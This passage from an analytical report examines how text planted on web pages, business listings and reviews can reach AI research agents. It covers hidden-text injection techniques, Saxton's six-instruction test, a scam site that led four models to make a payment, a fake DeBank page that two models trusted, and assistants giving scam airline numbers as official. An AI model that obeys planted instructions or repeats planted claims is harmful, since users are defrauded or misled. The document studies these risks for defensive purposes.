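Text at the end of a long page may never reach the prompt, because Co-STORM keeps only 1,000 words of retrieved text per turn and STORM keeps 4,000. OmniThink cuts pages into pieces and keeps the three most similar to each section of the report, which is in effect a second search inside the page. OmniThink repeated the planted text least often.

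Some pages never reach the prompt because the agent can't fetch them. Saxton (2026, *The limits of Claude's web access*) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for two days and found that most failures happened before Claude saw anything. Anthropic keeps a list of blocked sites, some websites block Claude's bots, and others require proof that the visitor is a real browser. The fetching tool doesn't run scripts, so sites that work like apps came back empty. Saxton also read the rules for bots on 35 news, shopping, travel and reference sites, most of them British. Eleven, including the Guardian and the New York Times, barred the bot that fetches pages for Claude's users. Map listings may reach an agent by a separate route, because platforms often supply them through APIs.

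The sample was hand-picked, but it suggests that when reputable sites block an agent, which an attacker is unlikely to do, they also leave the planted page with fewer good pages to compete with.

A site that can recognise an agent can refuse it or show it planted text that other visitors don't see. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes the second tactic, known as cloaking. An editor who clicked on the citation would find nothing wrong. Search spammers have long done this to search engines' crawlers, but the survey found no studies of cloaking against research agents in its main set of papers.

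Even after a successful download, Claude usually doesn't read the page itself. In Claude Code, a separate model call reads most pages and answers Claude's question about them. Saxton thinks this has a security purpose, since a planted instruction is less likely to reach the model that controls the tools. It does much less against a planted claim, which a faithful summary would repeat. The separation can also fail. In a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, cited by Saxton, the normal fetch failed, Claude Code downloaded the raw page with a command-line program instead, and text on the page tricked it into running an attacker's code. The attack succeeded up to 80% of the time in a small number of trials.

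Two tools from the same company can treat a page differently. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes tests of the version that Anthropic offers to developers, which appears to remove styling code before the model reads the page. In Claude Code, styling code had used up all the space allowed for content. The finding is tentative because it relies on Claude's own account of what it received, but a developer can't assume that planted text blocked in one product will also be blocked in another.

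### Six instructions on a page about bins

In September 2026 Saxton tested extraction directly (*Hidden prompts in web content*, 2026). He put up an imitation council page about bin collections, with an annual price of £52, £40 for a second bin, and collection days for two halves of the district. He added six instructions for AI assistants to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell him that the subscription was free.

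Each instruction was in a different place:

| Where he put it | Could a visitor see it? | Did it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A comment in the page's code | No | No |
| The text description of an image | Not normally | No |
| A block that the styling told browsers not to display | No | Yes |
| White text on a white background | No | Yes |
| An element one pixel in size | No | Yes |
| A note addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes |

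The result follows from how text extractors work. They read the HTML and keep the text inside the page's elements, but they don't apply the styling rules that tell a browser what to show, so they treat white text like any other text. This extractor dropped the comment and the image description because neither is part of the page's running text. Other extractors may keep them, and software that converts pages to Markdown, a simple text format, often keeps image descriptions.

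The four surviving instructions reached the prompt with nothing to distinguish them from the collection days. The same would probably happen with most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found hidden by styling on real sites.

Saxton asked his own system about the bins in three ways: from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the system gave the correct price and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and followed none of them. He checked afterwards and found no new file, task, email or agent.

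This was one person's test of one page on a system he had built. Five of the six instructions also asked for actions unrelated to bins, which makes them easy to recognise. The sixth, a false claim about the price, is closest to the danger for a writing agent, but it contradicted a price on the same page. Saxton doesn't rely on the refusals, because the next page will use different words. The extraction result is more reliable, since it depends on how the software handles HTML rather than on a model's judgement.

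### Two campaigns from search result to model

The two campaigns that Infosecurity Magazine reported in July 2026 went through all of these stages. In the first, someone built a website that posed as the documentation for requests-secure-v2, a software library that doesn't exist. According to Zscaler's report, the operator packed the page's code with terms that a programmer might search for when installing software or fixing an error. Zscaler's *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) shows the site among the top results for the library's name plus "api documentation". The site had almost no competition for that search, because nobody else had reason to write about an invented library. Zscaler doesn't show how the site ranked for more general searches. The operator also had ten repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that linked to this and similar sites, which gave agents another way to find them.

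The page contained the planted text twice. One copy was in the structured data, which described a $3 developer licence as the way to clear an error message and included a payment link. The other was in a block positioned far off-screen. Human visitors also saw a demand for payment. A screenshot would have missed both copies, a plain-text extractor would probably have kept the off-screen one, and raw HTML would have contained both. Zscaler thinks some agents give structured data extra weight because it looks reliable, but says this varies between agents and offers no measurement.

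Zscaler built an agent with tools for browsing and payment, put it in an isolated environment with no real money and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them made the payment: two of Meta's older Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so a model that didn't pay might have paid on another attempt.

There is also little sign that the scam earned anything from agents. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none matched the small sum the site requested. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that he suspects the operator kept the price low to fit within an agent's spending limit. An agent that only writes could still state in a programming guide that readers need a $3 licence, and readers might then pay.

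The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site had a nearly identical address with a different ending. Its operator filled the title and metadata with phrases such as "DeBank Login" and falsely listed the real company's site as the publisher in the structured data. A hidden block near the bottom of the page contained instructions for models to treat the site as the authoritative home of DeBank and rank it first for several searches. The method is similar to that of the plumber's page, and unlike the payment scam, it would work on an agent that can only write.

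Zscaler asked the same 26 models which addresses they could trust, and varied the other sources it gave them. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake page as legitimate when it came alone, and only GPT-5.4 did when it came with other web sources but without the official site. No model accepted the fake page when the official site was among the sources. The usual summary, that two of 26 models failed, combines the first two conditions. Zscaler reports no test of the fake page with the hidden block removed, so the branding and false metadata may have misled the two models without any planted instruction.

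A drop from one error to none is weak evidence by itself, but the explanation is plausible because a model that sees the real site can compare the two addresses. The researchers supplied the real site in this test, whereas a deployed agent has to retrieve it, and the searches where a fake ranks most easily are often those where the real business has a poor website or none.

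## Which parts of a business listing outsiders can write

A small plumbing firm may have a Google Maps profile but no website, so an agent writing about local plumbers might take most of what it knows about the firm from that profile. Strangers can influence almost every part of the profile, but most fields hold only a number, a few words or a choice from a menu. The owner can write whole sentences mainly in the business description and in replies to reviews, and the public can write them in reviews.

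The owner counts as a stranger here too, even if Google has checked that he runs the firm.

### Who writes what on a Google listing

Google builds its listings from public web pages (such as the business's own site), data licensed from other companies, contributions from users and owners, and its own dealings with the business. A false statement can therefore enter a listing without anyone typing it there, for example if Google copies a wrong phone number from a web page.

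Owners have the most control, but they must first verify the profile by satisfying Google that they represent the business. According to Google's *Edit your Business Profile*, an owner who later changes the business's name may have to verify it again. Changes usually appear after about ten minutes, though they can take up to 30 days according to Google's *Manage your Business Profile description*.

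Everyone else can suggest edits. Google asks them to sign in to an account, but its instructions don't mention proving a connection to the business. The user picks a field, enters a new value, and can add a photo as support. Google reviews the suggestion and may reject an edit that would change a business significantly, because such edits can be fraudulent.

| Field | Who can write it | What it can hold |
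|---|---|---|
| Name | Owner, or any user through a suggested edit | The name on the shop sign |
| Category | Owner, or any user through a suggested edit | A main category; the owner can add up to nine more |
| Address and hours | Owner, or any user through a suggested edit | An address, days and times |
| Phone number | Owner, or any user through a suggested edit | A main number; the owner can add two more |
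| Website link | Owner, or any user through a suggested edit | A link to the firm's official site |
| Features, such as outdoor seating | Owner, or any user through a suggested edit | Statements that a user marks true, false or unsure |
| Description | Owner | Up to 750 characters |
| Services or menu | Owner | Items and prices, for some businesses |
| Photos | Owner and users | Pictures, including pictures of words |
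| Reviews | Users | A star rating and free text |
| Replies to reviews | Owner | Up to 4,096 bytes of text |
| Questions and answers | The public asks; the owner or a manager can answer | Free text, in some categories and regions only |
| Editorial summary | Google's own writers | A phrase or sentence about a popular business |
| AI summary | Google's software | A few sentences drawn from reviews or other sources |

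The fields best suited to planting a false claim have almost no room for instructions to an AI agent. A fraudster could replace the phone number with his own, and a false category could lead an agent to include a general handyman in an article about heating engineers. Either change takes one suggested edit that passes Google's review.

The name field has room for a few extra words. Google's *Suggest edits to a place in search results* asks users to give the official name without added comments, and owners have to use the name on their signs. These rules do little to stop a plumber who actually trades under a name like "Best Plumber in Town" and has it on his sign.

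Reviewers have to reveal very little about themselves. In Google's *REST Resource*, the technical reference for software that manages a firm's reviews, a reviewer's record contains only a display name, a profile photo and a marker for anyone who chose to stay anonymous, with no field for proof of a visit or purchase. Google may know more internally, but an agent can't tell from this record whether the reviewer was ever a customer.

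Yelp, the review site, appears to require more of owners who reply to reviews. According to its 2024 documentation, when a reply arrives through a partner company's software, Yelp checks that the owner has claimed the listing and has an approved name and photo. Yelp also takes listing details from data suppliers, who can submit updates in bulk through its *Data Ingestion API*. The supplier logs in on behalf of the businesses, so a mistake or false entry in its records could reach Yelp without the owner signing in.

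### Planted text has to look like ordinary prose

The plumber can hide an instruction on his own website by using white type or pushing it off the edge of the screen, but he can't do this in a listing because he doesn't control its styling. Google tells owners to leave HTML and web addresses out of their descriptions. Developers who request reviews through Google's *Place Reviews* receive the text, rating, date and author as separate items, without any web page layout.

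Some markup or invisible characters may still get through. Google's technical reference describes reviews and replies as "plain text with markups" and doesn't specify which markup is kept. A ban on HTML also doesn't cover invisible characters, because they are part of the text itself. Yelp checks owners' replies for disallowed characters, but the example it gives is emojis, so the check may not cover invisible characters.

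Text planted in a listing therefore usually has to be visible to customers, competitors and moderators. This rules out the kind of hidden text that made up most of what Khodayari and colleagues found on websites, but it does little to stop planted claims, which work best when they look normal.

The length limits do little to prevent injection either. Zhang and colleagues changed the reports of research agents with about 13 planted words, and a 750-character description holds about 120 words. An owner's reply can run to more than 600 words, and Google's reference gives no length limit for reviews.

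These restrictions don't apply to the page that the listing's website link opens, where the owner can hide any text for an agent to read. Google asks users to link only to the business's official site. This rules out social networks and review aggregators, but an owner who wanted to give AI systems instructions for his own benefit would put them on the official site.

Yelp has similar rules for links, according to the *Yelp Integration Overview* from Yext, a company that sends firms' details to directories. Yelp rejects most links to social networks, other directories and payment sites. It may also reject a toll-free number that doesn't match the one on the firm's main website. This check could stop a fraudster from attaching his number to a real plumber's listing, but not from listing an invented firm, because he would control its website too.

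### How many reviews reach the agent

An agent can request listings through a platform's official API, which returns only a few of the reviews for each business. JustReview's *Google reviews API* (2026) reports a maximum of five from Google, and Tripadvisor's *Location Reviews* gives the same number for its travel site. According to a 2024 version of Yelp's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Yelp provides three short excerpts. More recently, Supergood's *The API Report Card* reported that customers on Yelp's more expensive plans get seven.

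| Platform | Reviews per business | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to 5 | The most relevant, by Google's own ranking |
| Tripadvisor | Up to 5 | The most recent |
| Yelp | 3 or 7 excerpts of about 160 characters | Chosen by Yelp |

A planted review's chance of reaching the agent can depend on how many reviews the business has. JustReview sells software that displays reviews on websites, and the median Google profile among its customers has 37 reviews. If Google picked five of those at random, one planted review would have about a 14% chance of reaching the agent. On a profile with five reviews or fewer, it would always reach the agent.

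A planted review that does get into the sample also carries more weight, because it is one of five reviews the model reads instead of one of 37. About a third of the reviews in JustReview's data are star ratings with no text, so there may be even less text to contradict it. JustReview's customers probably have more reviews than most firms, so a new or obscure plumber would be easier to misrepresent than these figures suggest.

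However, the platforms don't pick reviews at random. Tripadvisor picks the latest ones, so an attacker's review only has to be recent. JustReview found that the latest five reviews on an established Google profile typically spanned 53 days. If a Tripadvisor listing gained reviews at the same rate, a planted review would stay among the latest five for about two months, and the attacker could then post another.

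Google's relevance ranking is harder for an attacker to plan for. But Google also offers developers a "contextual" search that selects reviews to suit the request. An attacker might get a review selected by including the words of a likely search, such as "emergency plumber", as they would on a web page.

Yelp's excerpts are the shortest of the three formats, at about 25 words each, but that is still enough for a phone number or a one-sentence instruction. The attacker would have to place either one in the part that Yelp passes on, probably the beginning.

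These limits apply only to agents that use the official APIs. SerpApi's *Google Maps Reviews API*, a commercial scraping service, returns Google reviews in successive pages of up to 20. SearchApi's *Tripadvisor Reviews API Documentation* describes an API that returns all available Tripadvisor reviews, and Anysite's */yelp/businesses/reviews* returns Yelp review text, photos and owners' replies. An agent that uses one of these services is more likely to see any given planted review, but it also gets more genuine reviews to compare it with.

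The choice of service also affects whether an agent can still see a review after the platform deletes it. Google doesn't let developers store reviews from its official API, as JustReview explains, so an agent that follows the rules has to request them again for each article and should stop seeing deleted ones. SerpApi can return a saved copy of earlier results, which could include a deleted review until the service refreshes it.

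### Copies in other directories

Text from one directory often appears in another. Google shows hotel reviews from outside companies next to its own, and for some hotels it also shows review summaries licensed from TrustYou, which condenses reviews from across the web. TomTom, which makes maps and navigation systems, provides Tripadvisor reviews to developers through its *Points of Interest Details API*. A planted Tripadvisor review could therefore reach an agent whose developer never chose Tripadvisor as a source.

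Copying also makes a false claim look better supported than it is. If a supplier sends the same wrong phone number to three directories, an agent that compares them will find three matching listings that all come from one record. The plumber's real number might not be online at all. To judge whether matching listings are independent, the agent needs to know where each directory gets its data, which the listings may not include.

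Tripadvisor can remove a fraudulent review from its own site at once, but every company that copied the text must also update its copy.

### Platform AI summaries

An agent may also read a summary that the platform's AI wrote. Google's *AI-powered review summaries* describes short texts about a place that Google's Gemini model writes from user reviews alone. Developers can request these summaries through the same API as the rest of the listing, in countries including Britain and the United States. Google says it uses reviews from the past year and updates the summaries weekly.

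Gemini's review summaries give reviewers an indirect way to write text that appears under Google's name. In Google's examples, the summaries begin with phrases such as "People say", followed by points that customers often make. Because Gemini looks for common themes, a single strange review is unlikely to get into a summary, but twenty fake reviews that praise the same plumber's emergency service have a much better chance. The agent then reads that people recommend the service, but doesn't see the dates, names and repeated wording that might have made the individual reviews look suspicious.

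Google acknowledges a similar problem with Place Topics, the themes it extracts from a firm's reviews. It warns owners that abusive reviews can produce abusive topics and tells them to flag those reviews. It also says it doesn't remove short summaries just because they are negative or unclear.

A planted instruction has to affect the model that writes the summary, and the summary then has to affect the agent. The instruction never reaches the agent if the first model ignores it. If the model follows it, the summary may contain only a flattering sentence about the plumber, which a filter that looks for commands would not catch. Google's documentation gives no figures for how often either happens.

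Google also offers separate profiles for brands. Google's *Manage your brand profile description* explains that Google can generate a profile's description from the company's website and other data. The company can't edit this description directly, but a boast on its website could appear in the description, which carries Google's "AI-generated" label.

### Fake airline numbers in Yelp reviews

In December 2025, Aurascape, which sells security products for AI systems, reported that scammers had planted fake airline phone numbers across the web, including in Yelp reviews and YouTube video descriptions. The numbers led to call centres that tried to get money and personal data from travellers. The scammers put the numbers next to airline names and phrases such as "customer care", and wrote pages as questions and answers so that a model could quote them easily.

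When Aurascape's researchers asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them one of the scam numbers and called it official. Gizmodo identifies the assistant as Perplexity. A question about booking a British Airways flight produced the same number. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, gave several other false numbers for Emirates.

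The scammers planted claims, and Aurascape says explicitly that they didn't use prompt injection. They also didn't need to change an airline's own listing. Yelp's check, as Yext describes it, compares a number submitted in the phone field with the business's website, so it doesn't cover a number in the text of a review.

Aurascape's announcement doesn't show how much the Yelp reviews contributed. The campaign also used hacked government and university sites, and the announcement doesn't trace any wrong answer to a particular review or give a success rate. In some tests, the assistant drew on pages that contained a scam number but still gave the correct airline number.

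Gizmodo tried to get a fake phone number and failed. Perplexity warned Gizmodo's reporter about conflicting Emirates numbers online and pointed to the airline's website. Perplexity may have fixed the problem after Aurascape's report, or its answers may vary, and a few conversations aren't enough to tell which.

Aurascape believes this was the first real campaign of its kind, but another security company, ZeroFox, had described a similar one five months earlier in *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (July 2025). Its researchers searched for a travel company's contact details and found a PDF with false ones on a University of Michigan file-sharing site. Someone had uploaded dozens of these PDFs there in the previous 24 hours, covering organisations in several industries. The scammers reposted the same details on the book site Goodreads and in long lists of links on the text-sharing site Pastebin.

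ZeroFox thinks Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot accepted the numbers partly because they came from .edu and .gov addresses, but it reports no test comparing those addresses with ordinary ones. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) covers a later account in which the numbers probably came from several low-profile sites. If that is right, scammers may be able to succeed by repeating a number widely, without breaking into a respected site. Public reviews would be a good place to do this.

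Other reports support the general pattern. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public record of AI incidents, says that Google's and OpenAI's systems showed fake numbers that led to users being defrauded. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes an AI search summary that promoted a fake support number to users of a payment service. Neither report involves a review of a local business, and some of the reports may describe the same scams.

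None of these reports, nor the collections of planted instructions by Khodayari and colleagues, Google, Unit 42 and Sewani, identifies a planted instruction in a real map profile or customer review. The nearest case is the spa whose own website contained instructions for AI systems to praise it, since an agent could reach a page like that through the link on a listing. The two largest searches may have missed most map profiles and reviews, so someone may well have tried it in a review. The format wouldn't prevent it, because a customer can include a polite request to AI assistants in the review text.

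## What platform moderation removes and what it misses

A polite request to AI assistants would fit in a customer review, but the platform has to publish the review and leave it up. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google blocked or removed more than 292 million Maps reviews in 2025. Figures like this don't show what share of abusive text gets through. The checks behind them also look mostly for dishonest reviewers, so they may miss an instruction planted by an honest customer.

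### What the rules forbid

Google requires posts and edits on Maps to reflect real experiences and information. Its *Maps user-generated content policy* bans deliberately fake content, copied photos, off-topic reviews, defamation, personal attacks and "unnecessary or incorrect content". Owners and employees may not review their own business or a competitor, according to Google's safety report for Maps. Yelp forbids paid reviews and reviews written with outside AI tools, and its software marks down reviews by people who hide a tie to the business.

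None of these rules mentions text addressed to an AI system. Yelp and Tripadvisor list many kinds of abuse when they announce their latest figures, but neither lists planted instructions.

A moderator could still remove a planted instruction as off-topic or unnecessary. Google generally deletes a whole post if any part of it breaks the rules, so a customer who added a sentence for AI assistants could lose the entire review. But the rule is unclear on whether a request to recommend a plumber is off-topic in a review of that plumber, so someone would first have to decide that it is.

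Google has added protections against new kinds of abuse before. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it began removing reviews that criticised a business for its health policies or for complying with a vaccine mandate, according to Search Engine Land's *Google opens up about how Maps review moderation works*. It could add similar protections against text aimed at AI systems.

### From submission to penalty

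Moderation starts with checking the identity of the business. Google verifies owners before they can manage a profile, and Yelp screens new pages. In 2025 Yelp rejected more than 50,700 proposed pages in the United States and Canada for ties to spam, 29% more than the year before. It attributes the increase to better checks on emergency trades that attract scammers, including plumbing. These checks make it much harder to list an invented plumbing firm, but they do little to limit what a genuine plumber writes, since he can pass verification and then put anything in his description that the other rules allow.

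Profiles that no owner has claimed are easier to take over. *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* (Leader, 2025) describes a group that impersonated real locksmiths, took over their unclaimed profiles and overcharged customers. Google removed more than 10,000 listings managed by the group and sued the people responsible.

The next check happens when someone submits text, as Google's software assesses every review and suggested edit before publishing it. People couldn't do this alone, because Maps was already receiving over 20 million contributions a day in 2023 (Wichiencharoen, 2023, *How Google Maps protects against fake content*).

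Of the reviews submitted to Tripadvisor in 2024, the company's software passed 87.8%, rejected 7.3% and sent 4.9% to moderators (Tripadvisor, 2025). Moderators handled 13.5% of all reviews, either before or after publication. Software alone screened the rest, so a planted instruction that the software doesn't detect will usually appear without any employee having read it.

Platforms also look for patterns across many reviews. If Google detects a spike of spam on a profile, it removes the fake reviews, pauses new ones, alerts the owner and shows visitors a notice. Yelp looks for large numbers of suspicious positive reviews from one IP address and for reviewers who may belong to a group that trades reviews. It put 363 public warnings on business pages for such activity in 2025. A single review from an ordinary account doesn't produce a pattern like this.

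Users can report what the software misses. Yelp removed over 193,700 reported reviews in the United States in 2025, a quarter of them because they didn't describe first-hand experience. Google has a special form for owners when someone posts bad reviews and demands money to remove them. According to Google's *Report negative review extortion scams on your Business Profile*, owners submit dated screenshots of the demand and links to the reviews, and then a team investigates. An owner who only finds a strange sentence in a review has no demand to show and has to use the ordinary reporting process.

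Reports also depend on a person reading the review. An agent that receives it through an API is unlikely to report it unless a developer has added that function. On a listing that few people visit, agents could read a planted sentence for weeks before any customer saw it.

Trustpilot, a site where customers review businesses, reports that software removed 91% of the fake reviews the company identified in 2025, and more than 200 specialists removed the other 9% (Trustpilot, 2026).

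The penalties range from a deleted review to a closed account. Tripadvisor warned about 9,000 businesses in 2024 for rewarding people who wrote reviews. Yelp closed over 1.3 million accounts in 2025 and deleted the reviews from those it suspected of deception or abuse. Google restricted posting by more than 782,000 accounts in the same year. It probably also rejects many reviews without restricting their authors, because those accounts would have had to submit an average of about 370 reviews each to account for all 292 million rejections. That would let an attacker whose first attempt fails reword it and try again.

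### The figures platforms publish

The table combines announcements by Leader, Samantaray, Tripadvisor and Trustpilot with Google's safety report and Yelp's reports for two years.

| Platform and year | Reviews | Blocked, removed or marked down |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps, 2024 | 999 million published | More than 240 million blocked or removed |
| Google Maps, 2025 | Over 1 billion published | More than 292 million blocked or removed |
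| Yelp, 2024 | About 21 million submitted | 3% removed by Yelp, 18% "not recommended" |
| Yelp, 2025 | About 22 million submitted | 11% removed by Yelp, 17% "not recommended" |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million submitted | 2.7 million identified as fraudulent |
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 70 million submitted | 7.8 million removed as fake |

Google's figures imply that it rejected about 19% of reviews in 2024 and 22% to 23% in 2025. These shares are approximate because a review that Google published and later removed may be in both counts. Google's figures also cover every kind of rule-breaking, while Tripadvisor's and Trustpilot's cover only fakes, so the table can't show which company is strictest.

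Google rejects a larger share of edits to places than of reviews. In 2024 it published 94 million edits and blocked or removed more than 70 million, or about 43% of the combined total. It blocked 79 million in 2025. It also removed or blocked more than 12 million fake business profiles in 2024 and removed over 13 million in 2025.

Yelp's "not recommended" reviews are a separate category from the reviews it removes. Whether an agent receives them depends on the service that supplies its data. A scraper that collected them would pass on text that Yelp's software had classified as less reliable, possibly without the "not recommended" label.

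### Why a count of removals is not a catch rate

A catch rate is the share of abusive text that a platform stops:

catch rate = abusive texts caught / (abusive texts caught + abusive texts missed)

The companies publish how many reviews they remove, but they don't know how many abusive reviews they miss. Google removed 292 million reviews in 2025. If it missed 3 million abusive ones, it caught about 99%, and if it missed 292 million, it caught half. The published total would be the same in either case. Some of the removed reviews may also have been genuine, and those don't count as catches.

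A rise in removals is just as hard to interpret. The share of reviews that Yelp removed rose from 3% to 11% in one year. That share includes reviews that disappeared when Yelp closed an account. Yelp closed more than twice as many accounts in 2025 as in 2024, mainly because of scams involving fake airline support numbers. A few large scam campaigns could therefore account for much of the increase, even if the rest of Yelp's moderation did not change.

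Trustpilot's review removals rose from 4.5 million to 7.8 million while submissions grew by 14%. The company attributes the increase to its growth and better detection, and acknowledges that it doesn't catch everything. NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024* reports that Tripadvisor detected more than twice as many fake reviews in 2024 as in 2022, but the company had also tightened its policy and improved its detection since 2022.

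The number of AI-written reviews is very uncertain because platforms can count only the ones they detect. In 2025, Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 reviews that seemed to be AI-generated, about 2% of submissions, and in 2024 Tripadvisor removed 214,000, about 0.7%. Curtis Boyd predicted in an interview by Ellis (2025), in *Fake AI Reviews Are Ruining Google. What Can We Do?*, that AI-assisted reviews could outnumber human ones by the end of 2026. Boyd has a commercial reason to stress the problem, since his firm, The Transparency Company, runs a tool for detecting fake reviews, but the low counts from Yelp and Tripadvisor don't rule out his prediction.

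### Fakes that outsiders found

Outside investigations show that some fakes survive for a while, even in large groups. The British consumer organisation Which? (2019) told Tripadvisor that reviews of a hotel then ranked the best in Jordan looked suspicious. Tripadvisor soon removed 730 of the hotel's five-star reviews. It said that Which? had misunderstood how fake reviews work and relied on too little data, but the removal of so many reviews suggests that Which? was right about that hotel.

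In another investigation, Which? followed accounts that had posted fake reviews and found that one had given five stars to a business with a Trustpilot warning for misleading behaviour. The business still had a score of 4.9 from 974 reviews, and 91% of its five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed anything else. Trustpilot removed suspected fake reviews of the businesses linked to the investigation. An agent that received only the score and a few reviews, without the warning, would have had no sign of trouble.

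In March 2026, Italy fined Trustpilot €4 million. The Italian Competition Authority's *Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice* found that Trustpilot didn't do enough to establish whether reviews were authentic, including some it had labelled as verified. Trustpilot (2026) strongly disagrees and plans to appeal. Reuters' *Italy fines review platform Trustpilot $4.6 million for misleading consumers; shares slip* (2026) reports that the authority also objected that businesses could choose which customers to invite to write reviews. A plumber who invites only his happiest customers gets reviews that are all true but misleading as a set, and checking each review individually would not reveal the problem.

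Fake reviews are also easy to buy. Osborne's report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, *Five Stars Only* (2026), describes sellers who operate openly on Facebook and specialised websites that coordinate people or bots, using sophisticated methods to avoid detection. Boyd says the operators of fake listings keep large networks of Google profiles, which let them replace reviews that Google removes, and know how to create profiles that get past its spam filters.

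These accounts show that platforms miss fakes, but not how many. Because Which? chose businesses that looked suspicious, the proportion of fakes it found is weak evidence about the average listing. To measure a catch rate, researchers would have to submit known fakes and count how many stay up, or check a random sample of published reviews against customer records, and none of these investigations did either.

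### How repeated attempts and time online add up

Even a high catch rate can let a persistent attacker through. Suppose a platform blocks 95% of attempts, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. An attacker who submits 20 reviews gets at least one published with probability

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64%. If the platform blocked 99%, the chance would be about 18%, but 100 attempts would bring it back to 63%.

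The 64% chance of getting at least one review through assumes that the 20 attempts are independent. If the attacker submits 20 identical reviews and the filter either recognises that wording or doesn't, all 20 succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 5%. An attacker who changes the wording, account and internet connection each time gets closer to 64%. Platforms try to link attempts to each other for this reason, and Google can remove even reviews that passed the first check if it detects a spike.

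A higher block rate also makes each published fake review more expensive. At a 95% block rate, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average to publish one review. If each attempt costs £5 in accounts and labour, a published review costs £100, and at a 99% block rate it costs £500. That's too much for a prankster, but a plumber might pay it if one article brought him several jobs. Influencing a platform's AI summary would cost more, because one odd review rarely changes it. Publishing 20 fake reviews at a 95% block rate would take about 400 attempts, which would be hard to disguise as normal activity on a small firm's profile.

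A planted text that gets published does harm only while agents can still read it. The expected number of exposures is

exposures = surviving texts × agent reads per hour × hours online

An exposure occurs each time planted text enters an agent's prompt. If a planted review on a popular restaurant's listing enters prompts ten times an hour and the platform removes it after six hours, it causes 60 exposures. A planted review of a small-town plumber that enters a prompt only once a day causes the same number if it stays up for 60 days. Quick removal therefore matters most on busy listings, where customers are also most likely to report a problem, but a review on a quiet listing can cause as much exposure if nobody notices it.

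The removal figures above don't measure how long reviews stay online. Leader says that the vast majority of the 240 million reviews from 2024 that Google rejected never became visible. If "vast majority" means 99%, people could still have seen 2.4 million of them, and if it means 90%, 24 million. Google also rechecks reviews for new patterns of abuse, even months after publication. This makes eventual removal more likely, but it means that some abusive reviews stay up for months.

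Removal doesn't correct content that agents have already written. If an agent copies a false phone number from a review into an article on Monday and the platform deletes the review on Tuesday, the number stays in the article until an editor corrects it.

### Screening edits with Gemini

In April 2026 Google began using its Gemini models to screen suggested changes to place names before they appear on Maps. Samantaray gives the example of an edit that inserts social or political commentary, which a model may need local knowledge to recognise. A simple keyword filter might miss such an edit (PPC Land, 2026). Screening by a model could also help catch planted instructions, since a model can recognise a command even when its wording isn't on a list of known phrases. But in the announcement Google describes screening place names and doesn't say whether Gemini screens reviews for instructions.

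Google already had a model, trained with Gemini's help, that looked for suspicious changes to profiles. Leader's example is a café's profile that suddenly becomes a plumber's. The model blocked thousands of edits between January and April 2025, but Google stopped 70 million in 2024, so other checks must block most of them.

A wrong phone number is harder for a language model to detect than a strange name. If a fraudster replaces a plumber's number and changes nothing else, the profile still looks normal, so the software needs other evidence, such as the firm's website or the history of the account that suggested the edit. Google now emails verified and active owners about important edits before the edits go live. These alerts may help more, because an owner can recognize a wrong number. Profiles without a verified owner, like those the fake locksmiths took over, don't get this protection.

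Attackers can also target a language model used as a moderator, like the AI reviewer that the advertisement for military glasses was meant to influence. A model that only approves or rejects text can't leak files or write a false article, but the attacker only needs it to approve the hostile text. Samantaray reports no tests of whether hostile edits can manipulate Gemini in this role.

Gemini also shows people information from Maps and, according to PPC Land, began presenting local results with photos, ratings and business details in December 2025. If Gemini misses an instruction when moderating, a related model may also be more likely to follow it when answering a user. The two checks would then fail together more often than if their failures were independent. An agent built on another company's model might be less likely to share the weakness, though models can respond to the same wording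 for similar reasons.

### Truthful reviews with a slanted request

Platforms look for patterns that fit ordinary review fraud well. Tripadvisor found that 54% of the fraud it detected in 2024 was "review boosting", in which owners, employees or others tied to a business post praise for it. It linked 360,000 removed reviews to schemes that reward employees for positive reviews. Yelp investigates groups that buy or trade reviews. In 2025 it sent other platforms over 1,020 reports about these groups, and the platforms acted on 60% of them.

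These methods also work against many planted claims, and can remove them in bulk when the accounts behave alike. In 2025 Yelp removed more than 889,800 accounts tied to fake airline support numbers, but Aurascape still reported such numbers in Yelp reviews in December.

Suppose a real customer has her boiler repaired, likes the work and writes a detailed review. At the plumber's suggestion, she adds a line asking AI assistants to put his firm first. She has a normal account, nobody paid her, and everything she says about the repair is true, so the review shows none of the usual signs of fraud. To catch it, the platform would have to recognise the request to AI assistants, and none of the rules described above require it to look for one.

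Moderators are more likely to catch crude instructions. If a review of a plumber contains a command to ignore all other sources, a customer could notice it or a phrase filter could flag it. The companies don't report how many planted instructions they receive or reject.

Business owners have limited ways to fix a problem in a platform's summary. Google removes review snippets that it has attached to the wrong place and editorial summaries that list services the business doesn't offer. It has no similar ground for removing a review summary that accurately reflects dishonest reviews.

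### Search engines and the open web

The plumber can publish a page on his own website without a moderator's approval, and it stays online unless he or his hosting company takes it down or a court orders its removal. Search engines affect only whether people and agents can find it.

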